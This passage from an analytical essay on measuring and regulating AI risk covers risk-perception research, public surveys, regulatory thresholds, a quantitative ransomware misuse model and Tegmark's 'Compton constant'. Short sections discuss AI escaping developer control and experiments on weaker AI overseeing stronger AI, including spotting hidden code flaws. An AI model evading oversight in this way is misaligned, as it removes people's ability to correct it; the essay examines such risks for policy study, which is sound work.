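An incomplete total can be better than a blank, which officials tend to treat as zero, as EPA's analysis of its turbine rule showed. The Online Safety Act assessment priced seven kinds of harm, including fraud and child sexual abuse, and only described others, such as terrorism. It then calculated that the Act would pay for itself if it prevented 1.3% of online harms. This is a sensible way to use a partial count, because if the priced harms alone justify the cost, adding the missing ones can only strengthen the case.

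However, the argument works only if the harms are not overpriced. Cyberstalking makes up £218 billion of the roughly £255 billion total. That is about a hundred times the government's earlier estimate for cyberstalking of £2.2 billion over ten years, which Dutton (2021), in *Flawed Economics Behind Online Harms Regulation*, had already called not credible. The estimate rose after officials switched from police records to a crime survey that asked, among other things, whether anyone had sent the person more than one obscene or threatening message. They then assigned each of the 807,000 victims the full cost of a stalking case, £30,800. With the old figure for cyberstalking, the Act would have to prevent roughly 8% or 9% of the harms to pay for itself.

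On the other side, the assessment does not put a price on any loss of free expression. A count of chatbot harms would be just as lopsided if it left out the pleasure and help people get from chatbots. A partial count is most useful for a yes-or-no decision when the missing items all favor the same answer. It is a poor way to rank harms, because an agency using it would spend its money on whatever was easiest to measure. A developer judged by it could also improve its score by making its chatbot less depressing, even if the chatbot became more intrusive.

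### Adding tiny losses until they outweigh deaths

A British person who dies at 40 loses 273 WELLBYs, so the diffuse loss is equivalent to the loss from about 18,000 such deaths. If a government could prevent either the diffuse loss or 10,000 such deaths, and chose strictly by WELLBYs, it would prevent the diffuse loss, which many people would find monstrous.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon imagined a technician trapped under equipment in a television station, getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that comes close to his. On this view, we may add up small losses to compare them with other small losses, but never to outweigh a death.

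Another philosopher, Alastair Norcross, argued in 1997 that we already let small gains outweigh deaths. A lower speed limit would save lives, but most people think it acceptable to keep a higher one that saves each driver a few minutes. A defender of Scanlon can answer that each driver accepts a small risk in return for those minutes, whereas the technician is a particular person in agony. The difference is real, but it doesn't help much with AI policy, where the deaths a government might prevent usually also come from small risks spread over many people.

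A more practical reason to distrust the total is that multiplying by 100 million also multiplies any error. Changing the order of survey questions can shift the average answer by more than 0.05 points, and a shift of that size would add £65 billion to the estimated harm or remove it. Deaths are much harder to miscount than small changes in survey answers are to mismeasure.

A measured average loss of 0.05 also doesn't show that each person's loss is tiny. People answer the satisfaction question in whole numbers, so the average could fall by 0.05 because one user in 20 drops from 7 to 6 and the rest stay the same. Those 5 million people would have a serious complaint, and Scanlon's objection would be much weaker. This choice would be easier if researchers published the number of users who lost a point or more along with the average, though they would need a comparison group to separate the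 chatbot's effect from ordinary changes in satisfaction.

The objection doesn't apply when the tiny losses fall on the same person. Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each turn up the current on a victim by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, and it would be absurd for any of them to claim he had made no difference. Similarly, if 20 apps each take 0.05 points from the same user, that user loses a full point. A regulator who assessed the apps one at a time and dismissed every loss below 0.1 points as trivial would approve all of them.

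## Dread, unfamiliarity and the rejection of expected deaths

Deaths, QALYs and WELLBYs all measure how much harm a danger does. The public also seems to judge a danger by other things, such as whether people chose to face it. In 1969, Chauncey Starr asked how safe is safe enough and tried to measure how much difference choice makes.

### Starr's thousandfold ratio

Starr assumed that societies learn by trial and error how much danger to accept for a given benefit, so accident records should reveal people's preferences. He plotted each activity's risk, in deaths per hour of exposure, against its benefit in dollars per person. Activities that people choose, such as hunting and skiing, lay roughly on one curve, and those he regarded as imposed lay on another. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his main results:

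- People accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.
- The risk they accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit justifies eight times the risk.
- The death rate from disease seems to be a yardstick for how much other risk people will accept.

When Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's figures, they did not get the cubic relationships he had reported. Voluntary risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, and involuntary risk with roughly the sixth power. The involuntary curve had only four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. It is odd to call driving and flying involuntary. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily, and dropping it left a curve through three points. Even those points could shift greatly depending on how benefit was measured. Starr valued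 electricity at about $1,000 a person, based on how much national income might fall without it, while the industry's output came to at most $100 a person.

These new curves give no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk. The gap between the curves shrinks about 18-fold each time the benefit doubles, until they cross. Starr had also found that risk in mining rose with the cube of wages, but miners would be paid something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for that, the relationship became linear. They still thought choice and control mattered, and they noted that Starr had qualified his numbers with proper warnings that people citing him often left out.

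Accident records also can't show what people believed about a risk when they took it. Starr saw that more people drove as driving became safer, and thought this showed what risk society judged acceptable. But Americans' disposable incomes rose about fourfold while car travel rose about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could now afford a car.

### Nine scales and two dimensions

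Asking people is a more direct way to find out what risks they accept. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three other psychologists did this in 1978 with Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the method with a new sample and describe it in *What makes risk acceptable?*

Participants judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. One group ranked them by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant 20 times as risky. A second group did the same for benefits. Both groups then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity should be. In half of the judgements, people wanted the activity to be safer. This counts against Starr's method, which treats existing levels of risk as acceptable.

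Finally, everyone rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as how well scientists understand the risk and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. Ratings on some of the scales were correlated, so risks that seemed new, for example, also tended to seem poorly understood. The psychologists used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scores that could explain such patterns. Two scores accounted for 80% of the variation in the average ratings. Researchers now usually call them dread and unfamiliarity (or "unknown risk").

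The table gives the loadings, which show how closely each scale follows each dimension. A loading near 1 means the scale and the dimension rise together, and a loading near 0 means they are unrelated. The 2013 figures come from Fox-Glassman and Weber's repeat of the study.

| Rating of the risk as | Dread, 1978 | Dread, 2013 | Unfamiliarity, 1978 | Unfamiliarity, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be fatal | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.11 | −0.70 |
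| Dreaded | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | −0.20 |
| Killing many people at once | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Involuntary | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| New | −0.14 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Unknown to science | −0.28 | −0.10 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Unknown to those exposed | −0.39 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Delayed | −0.45 | −0.18 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The meaning of "dread" differed slightly between 1978 and 2013. In 1978 it was mostly about certain death, and lack of control was grouped with unfamiliarity. By 2013 lack of control was one of the largest parts of dread. Both samples were small, so some of the difference may be due to chance, though studies in the 1980s had also grouped control with dread.

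Nuclear power rated unusually high for both dread and unfamiliarity in 1978. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but hardly anyone dreaded them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, suggest that people associated reactors with nuclear weapons. In 2013 nuclear power still had the highest dread rating of the 30 hazards, at 5.3 out of 7, but it had fallen to tenth place for unfamiliarity.

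### Judging deaths and judging risk

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein examined whether people rate reactors as risky simply because they overestimate how many people reactors kill. They found technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 activities and compared them with risk ratings from league members, students, business club members and 15 risk experts.

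The experts' ratings followed the death counts so closely that the experts seemed to treat risk and yearly deaths as the same thing. The other groups' ratings were only moderately related to the counts. League members and students rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, although they thought it killed fewer people in an ordinary year than any other.

*Facts vs. Fears* describes experiments in which researchers told people that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People usually knew which causes killed the most and the fewest, but they overestimated rare and dramatic causes, such as tornadoes. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which actually killed about 15 times as many. Their answers also depended on the figure they were given. A second group, who were told that electrocution killed 1,000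 people a year, gave lower estimates for most causes, sometimes by a factor of five.

The evidence only partly supports the conclusion that the public rejects expected deaths as a measure of risk. The psychologists also asked how many people each activity would kill in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter of respondents expected nuclear power to kill 100,000 or more. The worst accident in the Reactor Safety Study would kill 3,300 people promptly. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and thinks such a year has a 1 in 100 chance, expects an average of 1,000 deaths a year. That person may judge risk by expected deaths, as an engineer does, and disagree only about the facts. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap for nuclear power to such fears of disaster.

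Disasters matter little for most of the other activities, so they can't explain the whole pattern. League members' and students' own estimates of deaths in ordinary and disastrous years, combined with ratings of dread and deadliness, predicted their risk ratings almost perfectly. None of the nine scales helped to predict the experts' ratings.

### What the averages hide

In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same questions to 75 Americans online. The respondents ranked the risks in much the same order as the league members had, with a correlation of 0.83, and two dimensions again explained most of the variation. But they called 66% of the existing risks acceptable, compared with 40% in 1978.

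People also no longer wanted the biggest safety improvements for the things they rated riskiest. Handguns had the highest risk rating, 77, but on average people wanted almost no change in their safety. Cars scored only 50, yet people wanted them to be five to eight times safer. So regulators can't assume that the public wants the most action on the dangers it rates riskiest.

The handgun result may also hide disagreement. It is a geometric mean, so if one person wants guns to be ten times safer and another would accept ten times the risk, their average is 1, or "no change", the same as if both were satisfied.

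The factor analysis that produced the two dimensions used each activity's average rating. It therefore helps explain why people as a group fear reactors more than swimming, but not why one neighbour fears a reactor and another doesn't. Agreement between individuals was weak. On a measure where 1 means that everyone ranks the activities in the same order, eight of the nine scales scored between 0.24 and 0.42. Averaging removes these differences, so the pattern may be less clear in any one person's ratings.

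The dimensions of dread and unfamiliarity are also less consistent within a single danger. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined Americans' views of Covid-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that the nine ratings did not always group into these two dimensions.

### What people think of AI risk

On the nine scales, people should rate extinction caused by AI much as they rated nuclear power in 1978. Nobody can opt out, the danger is new, experts do not understand it well, and it would kill everyone. The diffuse decline in life satisfaction should score low on dread, because people choose to use chatbots and nobody dies. If dread determined what people worry about, they would worry far more about extinction than about everyday harms.

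Surveys suggest the opposite. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. The University of Zurich reports that participants were more concerned about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about threats to humanity's survival, and that dramatic warnings of extinction did not distract them from those harms. One explanation is that the 1978 study asked people to rate the risk of dying, which left out harms such as losing a job. Another is that people think the immediate harms are much more likely.

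Many people say that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so only about 2% gave both answers. That means about one in fourteen of those who expected extinction named AI, and the share among other voters was only slightly lower. Some of those who expected extinction but did not name AI may think nothing can be done, or may have agreed with an alarming statement without believing it in a way that affects their vote.

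Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, reports that people's opinions of different uses of AI depended more on how useful each seemed than on worries about harm. Starr would have expected benefits to matter, but people in Fox-Glassman and Weber's sample did not accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

Few surveys ask how much risk from AI people would accept. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94% of 933 Australians surveyed expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Flying has about a 1 in 30 million chance of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year worldwide. The university says that expert assessments put AI's risk at least 4,000 times higher than aviation's, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times higher. Spread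 evenly over a decade, the low input for extinction used here comes to 6.4 million expected deaths a year, about 43,000 times aviation's toll, and the high input comes to 80 million, about 530,000 times.

The 94% is good evidence that people want AI to be very safe, but weaker evidence that they would set a limit of 1 in 30 million. People can want AI to be as safe as flying without knowing how safe flying is, and a risk per flight has no obvious equivalent for AI. In UQ News (2026), the researchers say that nine in ten Australians would trust AI more if governments required safeguards such as safety testing and independent audits. People can judge such proposals more easily than a probability.

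### Publics and experts

In the 1970s, experts on risk broadly agreed with one another and the public differed from them, but experts disagree among themselves about the risk from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. The paper also found that many AI experts knew little about basic AI safety ideas, so skill at building AI may not make someone a good judge of its dangers.

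*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares experts with 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. The audience's median estimate for human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was about 50% before the event and 70% after it. AI researchers who were asked almost the same question in a 2023 survey gave a median answer of 5%. Their mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend, so its answers are weak evidence about the wider public, but they show how much a single event can shift people's estimates, at least in the short term.

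Averages may be hiding different groups here too. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) criticizes research on public attitudes to AI for almost always comparing averages or looking for links between variables. This approach can't identify groups of people who combine their worries in different ways. For example, a survey might find moderate average concern about both unemployment and extinction when half the public worries only about unemployment and the other half only about extinction.

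### Error or value

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, thought regulators paid too much attention to public fears. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) he described a lawsuit over a waste site in New Hampshire. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Further cleaning, costing about $9.3 million, would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, with some protection from politics, to direct money to where it would save more lives.

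The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to hardly consider how likely an outcome is when it is vivid enough. In an experiment he cites, people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the possible harm was losing $20, they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. If voters treat disasters like the electric shock, officials who follow them will spend far too much on remote dangers. Linnerooth-Bayer's *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* raises the same worry about nuclear power and chemical accidents, because most early deaths do not happen in disasters.

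Slovic agreed that the public makes mistakes, but he objected to treating the whole gap between public and expert judgements of risk as a mistake. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he warned that well-intended policies may fail if officials do not understand how people think about risk. He also argued that the public has a richer idea of risk than experts do, because it includes things that a death count leaves out. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defended two of these, consent and fairness, which the value of a statistical life also leaves out. By her account, an expert who counts only deaths also makes a value judgement by deciding that consent does not matter.

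Experts also make factual errors. *Facts vs. Fears* describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of including the right answer, but none of the seven ranges included it. Professional mechanics who saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start barely noticed that several major causes were missing. A group of civil servants like Breyer's would be prone to the same overconfidence.

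The two sides are closer than they first appear, because Sunstein accepts that officials should respect people's considered values. One way to separate values from errors is to correct the facts and see which preferences remain. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes an experiment that came close to this. Researchers told people about the emissions and health risks of different energy sources and asked them to design a power supply that would halve emissions by 2050. They concluded that support for nuclear power would be much greater without dread. But someone who knows the health risks and still avoids nuclear power may have a reason, such as not wanting to leave waste to later generations, so the experiment doesn't show whether dread is a mistake.

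### Applying both views to AI

Public estimates of the risk from AI are hard to call wrong because nobody knows the true risk. Tornado deaths can be counted, so we can tell when someone's estimate of them is far too high. A voter who thinks extinction is likely disagrees with most AI researchers, but so do some experts, including Yampolskiy and LeCun. Officials could still correct clearer mistakes, such as confusing the risk over a century with the risk in a single year.

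Breyer thought fear led governments to spend too much on dangers that kill few people. His approach of ranking dangers by expected deaths would put AI near the top of any government's list, though, because even the low input amounts to 6.4 million expected deaths a year, more than five times the number of people who die on the world's roads. American voters put AI near the bottom of their list, so anyone who accepts even the low input should want the public to worry more. Someone who rejects that input could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion, so the dispute is mostly about the probability.

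Consent, fairness and control all count against imposing a risk of extinction. Everyone would bear the risk, while the profits would go mainly to a few companies and their investors. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute point out that Starr thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. They object that AI companies and safety organisations are now choosing the acceptable level as well. Their main concern is military AI, and they regard extinction as speculative, but people who fear extinction can make the same objection.

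Still, consent can't mean that every person has a veto. With 8 billion people exposed, somebody would always refuse, and the same rule would forbid most power stations. A collective decision has to replace individual consent, and the public's values don't determine how much risk that decision should allow.

Khlaaf and West also describe Starr's distinction between two scales for valuing harm. One adds up the total harm. On the other, which he called an individual scale of values, each further day of a person's disability is worse than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. On this second scale, the chatbot users' tiny losses matter less than their total suggests. Starr thought democracies use a mixture of the two.

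### Public concern in British regulation

HSE has tried to account for public concern while keeping its numerical measures of risk. Its 2001 document on risk considers both individual risk and "societal concerns", meaning dangers that could damage trust in the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as accidents that kill many at once or harm children. An operator whose plant poses a tiny risk to each neighbour may therefore still need to take further precautions.

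HSE has built some of these concerns into its figures. Its limit for workers is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year, but for members of the public exposed to an imposed risk it is 1 in 10,000. For a new nuclear station, HSE proposed 1 in 100,000. It has also valued preventing a death from cancer at twice the usual figure, because people seem willing to pay more to avoid that kind of death. These adjustments are modest. The limit for imposed risks is ten times stricter than the one for workers, whereas Starr's data had suggested a factor of 1,000, although workers may have less choice about their risks than the skiers in his data.

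The high estimate of the risk from AI, about 1 in 100 a year, is 100 times HSE's limit for the public, and the low estimate is eight times the limit, even with no allowance for dread. An allowance would change whether AI meets the limit only if the estimates were much lower. For example, a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year would meet the general limit but not the stricter nuclear one.

HM Treasury's 2005 guidance, *Managing risks to the public*, asked officials to assess public concern separately from expected harm, using six factors: how familiar people are with the risk, how well they understand it, how fairly its consequences fall, how much they fear those consequences, how much control they have, and whether they trust whoever manages the risk. Four of these resemble the psychologists' nine scales, which did not include fairness or trust. These assessments do not convert automatically into deaths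 or pounds, so a minister faced with great public concern and few expected deaths still has to decide how much extra safety to pay for.

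## Limits and estimates proposed for AI so far

Regulators already state the risk from automated driving in deaths per hour. The older measures suit it because a road death is easy to define, human drivers provide a standard for comparison, and the cars cover enough miles for analysts to count their crashes. For general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and coding agents, lawmakers and companies have mostly described harms to avoid without setting a permitted probability for them.

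### Deaths per hour of driving

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same places. It reported 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Deaths are too rare to compare over that distance. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so only 0.7 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, and having none would be weak evidence of a lower death rate. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill less often than human drivers do, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death.

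European Union Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation when a vehicle comes to market. Officials based the figure on accident data for existing cars, buses and lorries. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

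At an average of 30 miles an hour, the EU's figure equals one death per 300 million miles. American roads have between three and four times as many deaths per mile. A manufacturer with 1,000 vehicles on the road for 12 hours a day would need about seven years without a death to demonstrate that it meets the EU's figure, so approval has to rely largely on simulations, track tests and audits.

Aviation provides the model for this kind of limit. In 1988, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised that any failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft-years, assuming the aircraft flies continuously. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the equivalent is one in about 330,000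 aircraft-years.

The FAA's limit applies to each type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. The usual derivation starts from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and takes a tenth of that as the share caused by the aircraft's own systems. It then divides this 1 in 10 million among an assumed 100 ways those systems could fail catastrophically. The 100 is a guess, but engineers can at least list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail and test the parts involved. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI system.

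### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI companies have instead set limits on what their models can do before extra safeguards apply. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call these capability thresholds and contrast them with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems.)

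A company worried about biological weapons could set a capability threshold or a risk threshold. A capability threshold might require stronger security for any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A risk threshold might forbid releasing a model that raised the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. The company can test whether a model gives good laboratory advice. To estimate the change in the chance of an attack, it would also need to know how many people want to carry one out, what else stops them, and how well its safeguards work.

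A capability threshold is a surrogate measure, like core damage frequency. The NRC's staff could derive a permitted frequency of core damage from a permitted cancer risk, but AI companies have rarely stated a permitted risk from which to derive capability thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Most companies that published thresholds defined them by capabilities. In a 2025 review of industry practice, Campos and colleagues reported that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk it commits not to exceed.

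Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide later that whatever risk it has created is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to change its safeguards as better ones appear. But estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that Koessler and colleagues would not base a decision on them alone. A company that had to keep its estimated risk below a threshold would also have an incentive to produce a low estimate.

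Campos and colleagues want the tolerance to play a larger part. Ideally, a developer would state it as a probability and an amount of damage per year. Where damage is hard to quantify, the developer could describe a harmful event in words and give it a maximum probability. In their example, the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10% a year. That limit is very loose, since it would allow such damage about once a decade. The example also does not make clear whether the 10% applies to one model or to all models combined.

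The developer then turns the tolerance into two measurable targets, one for the model's abilities and one for the safeguards. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% yearly chance of an attack on a power grid. If a model that can solve a certain hacking test would raise that chance to 5% without safeguards, the safeguards must stop at least four in five attempts. If a more capable model would raise it to 20%, they must stop at least 19 in 20. If the best available safeguards stop only nine in ten, the developer cannot release the more capable model. The tolerance can also be calculated from the other two numbers, the risk without safeguards and the share of attempts stopped. A developer that publishes its capability thresholds and safeguards has therefore chosen a tolerance, even if nobody has calculated it.

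### Laws that give N without F

Lawmakers have been more specific about the size of a catastrophe. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only listed kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act close to California's version, and it takes effect in January 2027.

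These laws specify a size of harm, which an F-N curve plots on its horizontal axis, but not a frequency, which it plots on the vertical axis. California's law covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material", but does not say how probable a risk must be to count as material. A developer that thinks its model has a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to such an incident and one that puts the chance at 1 in a million could both publish a safety framework and comply.

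HSE's criterion for chemical plants also covers accidents that kill 50 or more people, and limits them to one in 5,000 years. A legislature could easily copy that frequency into an AI law that lacks one, but it would have to decide whether the limit applied to a model, a developer or the whole industry, and somebody would have to estimate whether a developer met it.

California's two thresholds for harm, $1 billion in damage and 50 deaths, are roughly consistent with each other. Together they imply $20 million a death, which is not far above the transport department's value of a statistical life. The diffuse loss of life satisfaction would fall outside the law, however large the total, because it involves no deaths, injuries or property damage and no single incident.

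European rules call for more analysis but don't give a number either. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model and estimate the most serious risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are.

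### A model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made the most detailed public attempt to supply such estimates. In December 2025 it published nine models of cybercrime and espionage, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The example they give in full is about ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A gang of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that the company has not updated. The gang steals the company's data, encrypts its files, and threatens to publish the data unless it gets a ransom.

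The analysts first estimated the damage from such attacks without AI. They divided an attack into nine steps that could fail and gave each one a probability, assuming the previous step had succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% |
| Find the important files and systems | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
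| Gather the data | 90% |
| Keep control of the software inside the network | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the files | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

This is the same multiplication that nuclear engineers use for pumps and generators. The analysts then multiplied the result by the number of gangs, the attacks each gang attempts in a year, and the average damage from a successful attack:

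10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Most of the damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The rest is the ransom, which averages $165,000 across all victims because only about 30% pay.

The number of gangs is much less certain. The analysts guessed that 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of these are ten-person gangs. They assumed that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the gangs that do both break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

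Three methods gave estimates of 150, 350 and 400 attacks a year, and the analysts chose 200. The estimate of 350 came from dividing the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Using the model's own rate of 6.4% would have given about 550.

Some of this can be checked against real data. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The match is encouraging, but the $600 million total also depends on the guess about how many criminals there are.

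### What AI adds to the estimate

To add AI, the analysts linked each uncertain number to a test of hacking ability. They chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two public tests and asked experts to imagine that criminals had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given one. The experts then estimated numbers such as the chance that each step of an attack would succeed and how many gangs there would be. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

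This takes a lot of expert time. The ransomware model alone required 50 such answers from each expert, in two rounds with a discussion in between. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight models, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

A computer then drew 100,000 random combinations of the answers and calculated the yearly damage for each. For the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers put yearly damage between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

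The simulated experts also gave some strange answers. They sometimes predicted that an AI system able to solve harder tasks would help criminals less, and in two of the nine models they estimated that criminals would do less damage with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because they left out some of the extreme values in the original estimates. Human experts also made mistakes. One gave a number that was only a third of the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure.

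Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results to make decisions. They assume that criminals can get around an AI system's safeguards, and they do not model how defenders would respond. They also note that a few enormous attacks might account for much of the expected damage, and that experts find it hard to allow for such attacks when they estimate an average.

The model is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is too low can say whether the model should assume more gangs, more attacks or a higher chance of success at some step. SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by sending a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the expert objected to all three. This was a very small test,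 with only one reviewer, but it could not be run on ratings of "high" or "low".

SaferAI also intends the method for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. For loss of control, there is no baseline risk without AI to start from, and no data like the ransom payments to check the estimate against. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption to jobs, so it would not help much with the diffuse loss.

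### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends in humanity losing control. He named it after Arthur Compton, whose reported limit for the chance of igniting the atmosphere was 3 in a million. Tegmark estimated the constant at above 90%.

He had some experimental evidence. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in four games. They estimated the overseer's chance of success when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The estimate was about 52% in a debating game and below 14% in the other three, one of which involved spotting a hidden flaw in computer code.

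These experiments are relevant and other researchers can repeat them, but the step from losing a game to losing control of the world is Tegmark's judgement. A developer can use several kinds of oversight at once and switch off a system that has won a game, but a system loose on the internet may get many more attempts than it would in a game. The constant has no time limit and assumes that the race goes ahead, so it can't be compared directly with the high input of 10% within ten years. If several companies calculated it with the same definitions, they could at least compare their answers.

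### Why nuclear methods transfer poorly

Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts on AI, cybersecurity and risk to discuss the obstacles to better estimates. Probabilistic risk assessment works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI operates in settings its developers did not plan for, and a new model may have abilities that make an earlier list of failures incomplete. An estimate built from a few chosen scenarios is therefore best read as a minimum. A minimum is good enough for deciding which of two safeguards to buy first, but a regulator checking whether a risk is below a limit needs a maximum.

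Adding detail to a risk model can make its estimates worse. A model with five uncertain numbers has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Most analysts cannot estimate so many relationships, so they treat the numbers as independent, even though an AI system that is good at writing malicious code is probably also good at hiding it. In the ransomware example, multiplying the chance of success at each of the nine steps by 1.1 would multiply the overall chance by about 2.4. If the experts all overestimated the chance at each step by a quarter, their overall estimate would be more than seven times the true value.

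Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, but most risk models describe a single moment. As criminals adopt AI for routine work, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it and so to measure the difference AI makes.

The most basic problem is checking the results. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that people most want to estimate have not happened. Analysts can still test whether a model's conclusions hold when its inputs change slightly. If they don't, the conclusions are unreliable, but a model that passes this test could still be wrong about the world.

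The experts thought that analysts should build several different models of the same danger. Two models' estimates of the damage might differ tenfold, yet both models might rank three safeguards in the same order. A company could then act on that ranking without knowing which estimate was right.

### A rating without a number

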